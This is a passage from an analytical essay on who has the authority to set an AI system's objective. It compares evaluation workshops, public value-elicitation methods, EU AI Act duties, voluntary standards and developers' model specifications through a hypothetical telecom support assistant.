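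The written reasons can also reveal a trade-off rule. In one of his examples, an assistant cancels a flight without asking for confirmation and passes because it did what the user wanted. In another, an assistant asks for an account number before securely verifying the user's identity, and fails. Both assistants omitted a safeguard, but the omission outweighed the attempt to help only in the second case. A compliance officer might have failed both, but can at least see from the written reasons what to object to.

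Husain suggests starting with about 30 examples and continuing until no new kinds of failure appear. Continuing past the first 30 is essential for finding rare failures. If an assistant makes a wrong promise in 1 per cent of conversations, a random sample of 30 has a 74 per cent chance of containing none. He also recommends choosing situations deliberately, which should help if they include those where the assistant might make a wrong promise, such as requests for refunds.

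Husain's guidance comes from his experience as a consultant, and he doesn't compare it with other methods. It seems best suited to products whose purpose is already clear. His main example is a tool for the software company Honeycomb that turns questions into database queries, and an expert can tell whether a query answers the question. At the telecom company, choosing the customer service director would largely settle the dispute between closing requests and avoiding wrong promises, because the director would decide what counts as the desired outcome. When companies have to rely on their leaders, Husain advises them to check their assumptions regularly against user feedback.

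### Workshops that aim for agreement

A standard that exists mainly in one person's head can also be inconvenient. In Databricks' *Measure AI Quality*, Jonathan Frankle, the software company's chief AI scientist, describes a customer who wanted to switch to a newer model. When asked how they would know whether the switch was safe, the customer's staff said that their "vibes guy" was on vacation and would check when he got back.

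Databricks runs workshops in which several experts develop a shared standard. They score a small batch of outputs separately, the organisers calculate how closely the scores agree, and the group discusses the differences before starting the next batch. In one case, three experts gave the same output a 1, a 5 and a neutral rating. Databricks claims that agreement can reach 0.6 with this method, compared with a typical 0.3. These are the company's own figures, and it sells software for building LLM judges. The 0.6 is also a best result, so the average improvement may be much smaller.

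Working in small batches is sensible, because a company that discovers such a difference after grading 500 outputs has to regrade all of them. But agreement may rise because the experts clarified an ambiguous word or learned about the product from one another, or because they deferred to the most senior person or chose a narrower criterion that is easier to apply.

The telecom company could test this with two inexpensive checks. It could give the written criterion to people who missed the workshop and see whether they score a new batch the same way attendees do. If they do, the text conveys the attendees' shared understanding. It could also check whether customers whose conversations passed have a working line a week later. If they don't, the raters have agreed on a poor criterion. Neither check would show whether repairs should be the objective.

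In his talk, Frankle makes one recommendation that bears more directly on objectives, which is that a team should write down what its product must do that a general chatbot wouldn't, and what it must not do. For example, he says Databricks' own chatbot should not talk about Snowflake, a competitor. This rule plainly serves the company more than the user, and somebody should state objectives like that openly and defend them.

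### Finding out what a disagreement is about

The three experts in the Databricks workshop might have disagreed about what a word meant or about what the product should achieve. Chiang and colleagues built MultEval to help a team tell these two kinds of disagreement apart. A user who dislikes a criterion rewrites it in a private workspace, tests the new wording on examples, and submits it as a proposal. Colleagues can comment or vote on it, and an administrator accepts or rejects it. The tool records who made each change and in what role, so people who join later can find out why a criterion is worded as it is.

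MultEval also labels each proposal with one of the five sources of disagreement from consensus-building theory. Suppose the telecom company's criterion is "The reply resolves the customer's problem". The table shows how each source could lead two managers to disagree about this criterion, and what might help.

| Source | Possible disagreement | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | One takes "resolves" to mean that the request is closed, the other that the line works | A definition with examples |
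| Mental model | One expects the judge to fail every reply that hands the customer over to staff, the other doesn't | Running the judge on such replies |
| Information | Only one knows how many faults are in street cabinets | Sharing the fault records |
| Goals | One wants to save staff time, the other wants fewer lines to stay dead | An option that serves both, or a decision by somebody with the authority to make it |
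| Taste | Both want repairs and honest replies, but they rank them differently | An explicit limit or weighting |

Rewording does not settle a dispute over goals, because both managers can accept the new wording and still want different things. For example, they might both accept "The reply serves the customer appropriately". The judge would then have to interpret "appropriately", so its verdicts would rest on a trade-off rule that neither manager chose. Voting on a dispute that a definition would have settled is a less harmful mistake, but it wastes goodwill because one manager loses for no reason.

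A team can test for this by giving both people the same conversation and all the relevant facts, then asking what they would have wanted the assistant to do. If they still want different things, clearer wording won't resolve the disagreement.

The categories are difficult to apply, even for people who study them. Two of the researchers agreed poorly at first when they sorted 40 proposed changes. They used the labels they eventually settled on to test a language model. With definitions and worked examples, the model's alpha was 0.61 for information and 0.54 for mental models, but only 0.26 for goals and 0.23 for meaning. Goals and meaning, where it scored lowest, are the categories a team most needs to tell apart when choosing a remedy.

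Chiang and colleagues nevertheless call the result a positive validation. They intend the labels as a starting point for discussion, which is reasonable, but the tool's instructions may also bias the labels. The model must consider the five sources in the order of the table and stop at the first that applies. Almost any sentence is slightly ambiguous, so the model could easily label a conflict over goals as a difference of meaning.

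The researchers tried MultEval in a 90-minute session with four teaching experts from the University of Notre Dame, who had evaluated a chatbot together before. Each expert first spent ten minutes writing criteria alone, using 26 questions from teachers and GPT-4o's answers to them. The group then had 30 minutes to write criteria together. They spent about ten of those minutes outside the tool, merging their lists and agreeing on vocabulary.

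The experts liked working together, and one estimated that a single person would have produced two or three criteria instead of the group's seven. They had only a few small disagreements, mostly about format and naming, so the trial barely tested the feature for diagnosing conflict. One explained that they shared an ethos and belonged to some of the same professional organisations. The experts also doubted that small changes in wording would affect the judge, and had no time to check. The trial did not test whether the criteria were any good.

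The administrator's role caused more trouble than the criteria. At first the experts didn't want to appoint an administrator because, as one of them said, "we're all equal". Soon after starting, they changed their minds and chose him. Some thought the administrator would decide which criteria to include, and the software does give only the administrator this power. But he saw his role as purely logistical and said he was not the final arbiter. He accepted every proposal without review, which worked because the group had already discussed them.

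At the telecom company, a project manager whose only job is to keep the list of criteria might gain the same power without anyone intending it. The head of operations and the compliance officer would probably notice only when the project manager rejected one of their proposals. They would do better to agree beforehand on who can accept a change, who can veto one, and what happens if they disagree.

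### Letting outsiders' preferences count

So far, the people consulted have mostly been employees or members of the organisation concerned. An early attempt to give outsiders direct influence on an algorithm came from 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes donated food to organisations that distribute it. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as travel time and local poverty. Software then modelled each person's preferences.

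For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients and gives them points by rank, and the recipient with the most points comes first. This method, the Borda count, violates one of Arrow's conditions, because adding a recipient can change the order of two existing ones. The researchers tested the algorithm on past donations and found that, by their measures, it distributed food more fairly than staff had. The tool was designed to give staff a ranked list with explanations and leave the final choice to them.

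A company could copy this procedure if it makes the same kind of decision many times and can describe each option by a few features. The telecom company could use it to decide which faults its technicians should repair first. It would be much less useful for deciding what the support assistant is for, because people can't choose between paired options until somebody has listed the features that matter.

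### Interviewing the public about values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) let participants say for themselves what matters, using a procedure they call Moral Graph Elicitation. It starts with a difficult request to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. Participants say how the chatbot should respond, and GPT-4 interviews them about their reasons.

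If someone answers with a slogan or a rule, the interviewer asks what good thing the rule is meant to enable, much as Keeney asks why a wish matters. The interviewer may also ask about a choice the person once made or someone they admire. It then writes a "values card", which lists what to pay attention to in such a situation, and the participant edits the card until it is right. One card for the abortion question involves looking for people with more life experience who could help the girl gain perspective.

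GPT-4 next writes short stories in which an imaginary person moves from one participant's value to another's. Other participants read the stories and say whether the person has become wiser. If a majority says yes, the second value ranks above the first for that kind of situation. These rankings form a network called the moral graph. The researchers find the winning values with PageRank, an algorithm originally developed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if people judge it wiser than other high-scoring values.

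The researchers tried the procedure with 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. It took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 per cent of participants arrived at a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links between them, and 89 per cent of participants thought their own value had a fair place in it. The graph contained only one small cycle, which the researchers ignored when combining the results.

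The fairness result is encouraging, because people whose value did not win could still accept the outcome. It is less clear whether the links reflect the participants' own views of wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote the story instructions to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. They could test this by having GPT-4 write a second story for each pair, in which the person moves the other way. If participants approved of both, the link would depend more on how the stories were written than on the values themselves.

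When participants chose values that would be wise to apply to their question, they were about as likely to pick cards written for a different question (38.3 per cent) as cards written for their own (38.2 per cent). The researchers conclude that the values generalise to new situations. Another possible explanation is that the cards were too general to distinguish advice on abortion from advice on a child's homework.

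The procedure also excludes considerations that matter only as a means to something else. A finance officer's concern about the cost per conversation would probably not qualify as a value, although the telecom company can't ignore it. The graph ranks values but doesn't show how much of one is worth giving up for another. In 2024 the researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so their results concern what people thought of the process, not how an AI system behaved afterwards. They said they were preparing to train one on a larger graph.

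### Outcomes from the public, rules from experts

Moral Graph Elicitation asks ordinary people how a chatbot should respond, which requires them to guess what effect a response will have. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, separate these two questions. Somebody may want a chatbot to help a user survive a health crisis but have no idea which reply would do so. They therefore ask the public which outcomes it wants and ask experts which rules would produce them. They tested this on three kinds of mental-health questions, from requests for information to emergencies. The procedure has five steps:

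1. About 300 members of the public discuss online what the chatbot should achieve or avoid, and GPT-4 turns the most widely supported statements into draft objectives.
2. Seven mental-health experts refine the drafts in a two-hour workshop.
3. About 300 members of the public vote on the new versions. An objective survives if more than 75 per cent support it overall and more than 66 per cent do so in the least supportive group.
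4. The experts, with help from GPT-4, write rules for the chatbot's behaviour and judge whether each rule would help or hurt each objective.
5. A language model scores the chatbot's replies against the rules.

The researchers calculate a rule's weight by taking, for each objective, the share of experts who think the rule would help minus the share who think it would hurt, then averaging the results over all objectives. A reply gets a mark for each rule, from −1 for breaking it to 1 for following it, and its total score is the weighted average of these marks. If it follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2, it scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.5.

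Between 96 and 98 per cent of the public supported the final sets of objectives. In each vote, support was at least 92 per cent in every group defined by age, religion, party and other characteristics. To test the scoring, mental-health experts rated 65 replies by how well they matched the objectives. Their ratings correlated at 0.84 with the scores from the rules.

The high support partly reflects the procedure, which removed every objective that divided people. In an earlier process, a whole policy for a chatbot's behaviour on mental health received only 76 per cent support from the public. Konya and colleagues suspect that support was higher this time because they separated outcomes from predictions, which is plausible, but they did not run the two methods side by side. Objectives may also be more popular than whole policies simply because they are less specific. Nearly all of the telecom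 company's customers would support "Problems get solved", but this would not show how many would accept a higher price for it.

The scoring also gives each objective equal weight, because it averages a rule's effects over all objectives, and the public never discussed this way of making trade-offs. The experts predicted which rules would help without testing them on users, so a correlation between their rules and their ratings of replies can't show that anyone's mental health would improve.

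Despite these weaknesses, the division of labour would suit many companies. A telecom customer knows she wants her line to work, and a technician knows which questions reveal a fault in the street cabinet. *Chain of Alignment* reports a measurement method and does not describe a deployed chatbot. Three of the researchers have since worked on PolicyPad (Feng and colleagues, 2026), a tool that lets groups draft and try out rules for a language model together.

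### Consultation without power

A common criticism of such exercises is that they change little if the organisation can ignore the results. Sherry Arnstein made this argument about American city planning in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which counts consultation as tokenism if nothing assures people that their views will have an effect. For example, a telecom company could interview 500 customers, launch the version of its system it had already chosen, and still advertise that it had consulted them.

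The studies described here give the criticism some support. In *Chain of Alignment*, the public could reject an objective, but only after experts had rewritten the objectives, and experts later wrote the rules without another public vote. Participants in Moral Graph Elicitation had no control over whether anyone would use their graph. Even in Lee and colleagues' study, where participants' preferences fed directly into the rankings, the charity's staff made the final decisions.

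One reply is that consultation can change a decision by providing information. If the telecom company doesn't know that customers are giving up, hearing from them may make it reconsider the closure rate. Participants may also lack the knowledge to make the whole decision, and they don't have to answer to the regulator for it. This reply works when the company and its customers want the same outcome, but it is much weaker when their interests conflict, because a company that already knows customers want a technician may still decide that technicians are too expensive.

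A company can choose a middle option between consultation and a full vote by committing itself in advance. For example, it could promise not to launch any version that leaves more customers without a working line than the call centre does, and let a customer panel check the figures. The panel would not choose the objective, but the company would break its promise if it collected the panel's views and then disregarded them.

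## Who has the authority to decide the objective

The telecom company has to know which choices it has the authority to make before it promises its customers a say in what the support assistant is for. Laws, voluntary standards and model developers' rules all assign some of these choices. Most of these documents cover what an organisation should do once it has a purpose, but few require anyone to choose one.

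### Purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a "deployer". A "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The Act also defines performance as the ability to achieve that purpose, so a deployer that buys a finished system also gets a legal standard of success written by another company.

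If the telecom company commissions an assistant built on another firm's model and launches it under its own name, it also seems to fit the definition of a provider. The intended purpose is then whatever the company's own documents describe. If the head of operations writes those documents alone, "closing requests without staff" could become the assistant's legal purpose as well as its practical one.

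Most of the Act's duties for deployers apply only to high-risk systems, which include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An ordinary support assistant is not among them, but software that assigns jobs to technicians based on their past behaviour might be. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant to the system's intended purpose. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and stop using the system and alert the authorities if it may present a serious risk. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them.

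All these duties apply to a system whose purpose is already set. A company could comply with them all without anyone there ever having discussed that purpose. The people who oversee the system must have "authority", but only to oversee its use.

Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. *Article 27* of the EU AI Act applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. *Recital 96* gives education, health care, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of these public services.

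In the assessment, the deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. It then sends the results to the authority that supervises the market.

Suppose a public hospital uses software to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, the hospital would have to record the risk that elderly patients wait too long, but it would not have to decide how much longer they may wait so that others can be seen sooner. None of the assessment's six parts requires the hospital to ask patients. However, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, a legal article, argues that Article 27 is only a minimum standard and that national authorities may demand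 more rigorous scrutiny. On that reading, a government could require its hospitals to justify the software's objective.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the Act if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Suppose the telecom company buys an assistant meant for fault reports and then uses it to decide which customers may pay for a phone in instalments. Assessing people's credit is a high-risk use, so the company would take on the provider's duties, such as technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

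But this rule applies only if the new purpose is high-risk. If the company changes the assistant's objective from getting faults repaired to closing requests, Article 25 would not apply, even though the customer with the dead line may be much worse off.

None of the duties described here binds a deployer yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a regulation amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, and the text on EUR-Lex shows that it delays Articles 25 to 27. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then will be exempt until somebody significantly changes their design, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

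The amendment also affects companies that repurpose a system. The original provider must give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations, and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A deployer should therefore check for such a clause before repurposing a system it has bought.

### What the voluntary standards require

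The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the American standards institute NIST is voluntary and has four parts, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Map, an organisation should understand and document what the system is for, where people will use it, and which laws and expectations apply. It should also document its goals, define the system's business value, decide how much risk it will tolerate, and collect requirements, such as respect for users' privacy, from the people involved. The results should help it decide whether to go ahead with the system.

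Risk tolerance and the decision to go ahead are choices, but the framework treats the purpose more as a fact that the team finds out and writes down. If the head of operations and the compliance officer have different purposes in mind, the team could document both and still have no way to choose between version A, which closes more requests, and version B, which makes fewer wrong promises.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI. To be certified against it, a company must set objectives for its use of AI that fit its AI policy and are measurable where practicable. It must also plan who is responsible for each objective and how to evaluate the results. Top management must make sure that these objectives are set. But a company could adopt both "more requests closed" and "fewer wrong promises" as objectives without stating which takes priority when they conflict.

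IEEE 7000 (2021), a standard for dealing with ethical concerns during system design, goes furthest towards value elicitation. Its process runs roughly as follows:

1. The team describes how the system would work in practice and identifies the people it would affect, directly or indirectly.
2. It asks them what harms and benefits they expect, what the system would do to people's character if everybody used it, and which duties it might violate.
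3. It groups the answers under core values and describes how each value would show in the system.
4. It ranks the values and obtains management's commitment to them.
5. It turns the values into requirements that engineers can build and test.

A customer might say she doesn't want to be fobbed off. The team could record this under honesty and require the assistant to tell her when it cannot fix a fault. Ranking honesty above efficiency would also give the company part of a trade-off rule. But the ranking doesn't determine how many closed requests to give up to avoid one wrong promise, so the company would still need swing weighting or a strict limit.

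| Document | What somebody must decide | What somebody must record |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Who oversees the system | The system's logs |
| AI Act, Article 27 | What to do if harm occurs | How the deployer will use the system, whom it affects, and the risks |
| NIST framework, Map | How much risk to tolerate, and whether to go ahead | Purposes, goals and requirements |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Objectives, and who is responsible for them | The objectives |
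| IEEE 7000 | Which values rank highest | Values, their ranking, and the resulting requirements |

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews what such standards leave unresolved for the most capable general-purpose models. An organisation's objectives may conflict, and they can change as the models do. The standards treat setting objectives as an early step but also recommend constant revision, so it is unclear when a team knows enough to commit. Many frameworks encourage organisations to involve the people affected, but methods for doing this systematically are limited or little used.

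The review is mainly about safety rather than companies' commercial aims, but it illustrates how easily the choice of objectives stays with developers. Ziosi and colleagues suggest who should work on each open problem. For all three problems about objectives, they list developers' safety and policy teams alongside researchers and, in one case, independent oversight bodies. They don't list deployers or affected members of the public for any of the three.

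### What the developer has already chosen

A company that builds on someone else's model inherits objectives that the developer trained into the model. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documentation of six model families from five companies to find out who chose these objectives and which take priority when they conflict. The objectives of all six families include some form of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness.

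Chalkidis found no statement of who had decided the objective for three of the six models (Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen). Some early papers were more open. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in 2022 that their model followed their own preferences and, through them, the company's. Anthropic's researchers wrote that year that researchers alone should not decide such questions, and suggested that an independent organisation could help. Later documentation rarely covers the subject.

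Developers also rarely explained what should happen when objectives conflict. OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness first when they labelled early training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Meta told some of its annotators to put harmlessness first if a request could lead to a problematic answer. Anthropic collected data on helpfulness and harmlessness separately and adjusted the balance afterwards.

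Annotators made some of these choices themselves. OpenAI selected its 40 contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers, whereas Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Both groups were doing paid piecework and probably did not see themselves as deciding what millions of users would get.

The survey is a working paper by one author and relies on what companies published, mainly in technical papers and reports. If a report doesn't name a decision-maker, the company may still have had one. OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 now set out the companies' priorities in much more detail than these reports do. The table compares that constitution with the December 2025 version of the Model Spec.

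| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| What a deployer may set | The task, tone, persona and permitted topics, within OpenAI's rules | The same, and how far users may change the model's behaviour |
| What the developer reserves | Rules that no deployer or user can override, for example on weapons of mass destruction | A few absolute prohibitions, and an order of priority that puts safety and ethics above helpfulness |
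| What users keep | Control over anything that neither OpenAI nor the deployer has fixed, and safety advice in an emergency | A short list of protections that a deployer cannot remove |
| What the model does when instructions are silent | Infers what the deployer and user probably want, falls back on defaults, and asks if a wrong guess would be costly | Helps within the spirit of the deployer's instructions and uses judgement about limits |

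The documents differ most in how they protect users. Anthropic's lists protections against the deployer. For instance, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so they can look for help elsewhere, and it should not deceive them in ways that damage their interests. OpenAI's document protects users mainly through the rules that bind everybody, and otherwise gives them whatever freedom the deployer allows.

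These protections are a minimum and do not replace an objective. An assistant built on Claude should tell the customer with the fault in the street cabinet that it can't help her, but the constitution doesn't entitle her to a technician. Both documents describe what the developer intends, and models do not always behave as intended.

When a company's instructions don't cover a situation, the company leaves part of the decision to the model's developer. If the telecom company's instructions cover refunds and politeness but not when to call a technician, a model trained on either document has to infer what the company would want. Its inference may be sensible, but it will depend partly on defaults that OpenAI or Anthropic chose for all their customers and can change in the next version.

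### The argument against delegation

None of these documents makes a test result the source of a system's purpose. But a company can easily slip into treating it as one, for example by launching whichever version scores best. The argument against delegating the objective to technical evaluation has four steps:

1. An evaluation can name the better of two systems only if somebody has supplied criteria and, where these conflict, a trade-off rule.
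2. Choosing the criteria and the rule favours some people's interests over others.
3. Skill in measurement gives nobody the authority to make that choice.
4. Technical evaluation alone therefore cannot settle what the system should aim for.

The first step is mostly logic, and it holds even if one version dominates the other, because somebody must still have listed the criteria.

The second step is a factual claim and is usually true. Version A saves the finance officer money, and version B spares some customers a false promise. The claim is false when everyone affected would choose the same version, or when the difference is too small for anyone to care about. An evaluator who decides in those cases does no harm.

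The argument depends most on the third step, which is a moral claim. Older safety industries separate the two roles fairly clearly. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An engineer can calculate whether a reactor meets the limit, and may know better than anybody what a stricter limit would cost, but that expertise does not entitle the engineer to relax the limit.

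Engineers helped to write those limits, as they should, since a limit that nobody can meet or measure is useless. This is consistent with the argument as long as their role is to advise a body that can be held accountable for the result.

The conclusion leaves open who should decide. It might be an owner, a board, a regulator or the public. It also doesn't imply that a board will choose better than an evaluator would, because a board with every right to decide may be badly informed and decide badly.

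### Giving evaluators a mandate

Organisations often delegate decisions about other people's interests. Owners appoint directors, directors appoint managers, and a manager may let one trusted expert decide which conversations pass. If the board of the telecom company tells its head of evaluation to choose between A and B and accepts the result, the head of evaluation seems to have all the authority needed. Delegating may also be wise, because the head of evaluation has read thousands of transcripts, none of which the board has read.

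This objection refutes any claim that evaluators must never decide, and it narrows the conclusion more than any other objection does. An evaluator with a mandate may choose the trade-off rule, but the authority to do so comes from the mandate, and the evaluator's skill is only a reason to give them the mandate.

An evaluator has a genuine mandate to choose between two versions only if the board understood the choice it was delegating. If the directors believe that one version is technically better and ask the evaluator to find out which, they have asked for a measurement. If the evaluator then gives closure a weight of 0.6 without telling them, nobody has authorised that weight. But if the directors know that version A closes more requests and version B makes fewer wrong promises, and still leave the choice to the evaluator, they have delegated it. The same applies when the choice is left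 to an LLM judge, though the company itself will have to answer for the outcome.

A company also can't hand over authority that it doesn't have. Its board cannot authorise the evaluator to accept promises that consumer law forbids, or to remove the protections that a developer reserves for users. Even if the board's mandate is clear, customers have not agreed to let the evaluator trade away their interests. Whether they needed to agree depends on what companies owe their customers, which the board's mandate doesn't determine.

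### Learning from the evaluation

Another objection is that the argument seems to assume people choose an objective before evaluators measure it. Criteria drift suggests that people often don't know what they want until they see what a system does. A compliance officer who has only imagined wrong promises may discover from real transcripts that most are harmless slips and a few are disastrous. On this view, people form the objective by evaluating the system, and a company that insists on deciding first will commit itself to a worse one.

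The experiments support much of this, so the conclusion cannot mean that the objective must be complete before testing begins.

But it matters who does the learning. Evaluation can give people good reasons to change their minds, but it cannot determine whose change of mind should count. If only two engineers read the transcripts, the criteria will change to suit what they notice. The compliance officer and the customer may each learn something different from the same transcripts. Whoever picks the transcripts also influences what everyone learns, since nobody will learn to care about technicians from a batch without street-cabinet faults.

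### A model that infers the purpose

Committees are bad at stating what they want. They forget cases, name whatever is easy to count, and settle for wording that nobody objects to. A capable model could read every contract, complaint and repair record, and might infer that the company wants working lines even though its brief mentions only closed requests. Developers already ask models, in their documents, to follow the spirit of the instructions they receive. As models improve, they may infer a company's aims more accurately than a committee can state them. A company that insists on its own clumsy statement would then serve its purposes less well.

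This objection is a good reason to let the model infer how to fill the many small gaps in any brief, which reduces how much people have to spell out. Nobody can list every situation in advance, and a company that tries will probably produce worse instructions than one that explains its purpose and sets a few firm limits. A model could also draft objectives and point out contradictions that the managers have missed.

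Inferring the objective works less well when people want different things, because there is no single purpose to infer. Even if a model perfectly predicted that the head of operations would choose A and the compliance officer B, the company would still have to decide between them. Past decisions don't fully solve this either, since policy capturing, which infers priorities from those decisions, can mistake the effect of a technician shortage for a deliberate choice.

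Predicting a decision accurately does not give a model the authority to make it. Somebody who knows exactly how a friend will vote is still not allowed to cast the friend's vote. People care about deciding for themselves partly because they may change their minds, and partly because someone has to explain the decision to those who lose by it. A company could ask a model to guess what its managers would choose, and the managers could quickly approve the guess. But their approval would be the decision, and they would have to understand the trade-off involved well enough to reject the guess.

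### Letting profit decide

If a business exists to make money, it may seem to have an objective already. It can use its accounts to convert closures and wrong promises into euros and see which version earns more, so no one needs to argue about how to weight them. Profit also reflects what customers want, arguably more accurately than a workshop would, because unhappy customers will leave.

Suppose the telecom company handles 100,000 conversations a month, and each request that staff have to handle costs €4. Version A closes 15,000 more requests than B, which saves €60,000, but it makes 3,000 more wrong promises. A therefore earns more than B only if a wrong promise costs the company less than €20. Estimating that cost is a technical job that an evaluator could do.

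But the cost of a wrong promise depends partly on whose losses are counted. If the company refuses to honour these promises, each might cost it only €2 in complaint handling but cost the customer €40. A is €54,000 ahead if only the company's losses count, while B is €66,000 ahead if customers' losses count as well. The company can't use profit to decide whether to count customers' losses, because a measure of profit already leaves them out.

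Customers who bear those losses can sometimes reduce the company's profit by leaving, but many won't notice a wrong promise until the refund fails to arrive, and some will be tied to a two-year contract. The technician with a worse schedule and the flatmate on the shared line aren't customers. The period over which profit is measured also matters, because a version that earns more this quarter may lose customers next year. Ziosi and colleagues also note that effects on the public good and harms that are hard to quantify are difficult to capture in cost-benefit analysis. Public bodies and charities don't have profit as a default objective.

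The objection still narrows the conclusion for companies whose owners have knowingly chosen profit as the objective, within the limits of the law and their promises to customers. Once the owners have also chosen the period over which to measure profit and decided whose losses to count, an evaluator can settle many everyday choices by calculation, perhaps including the one between A and B.
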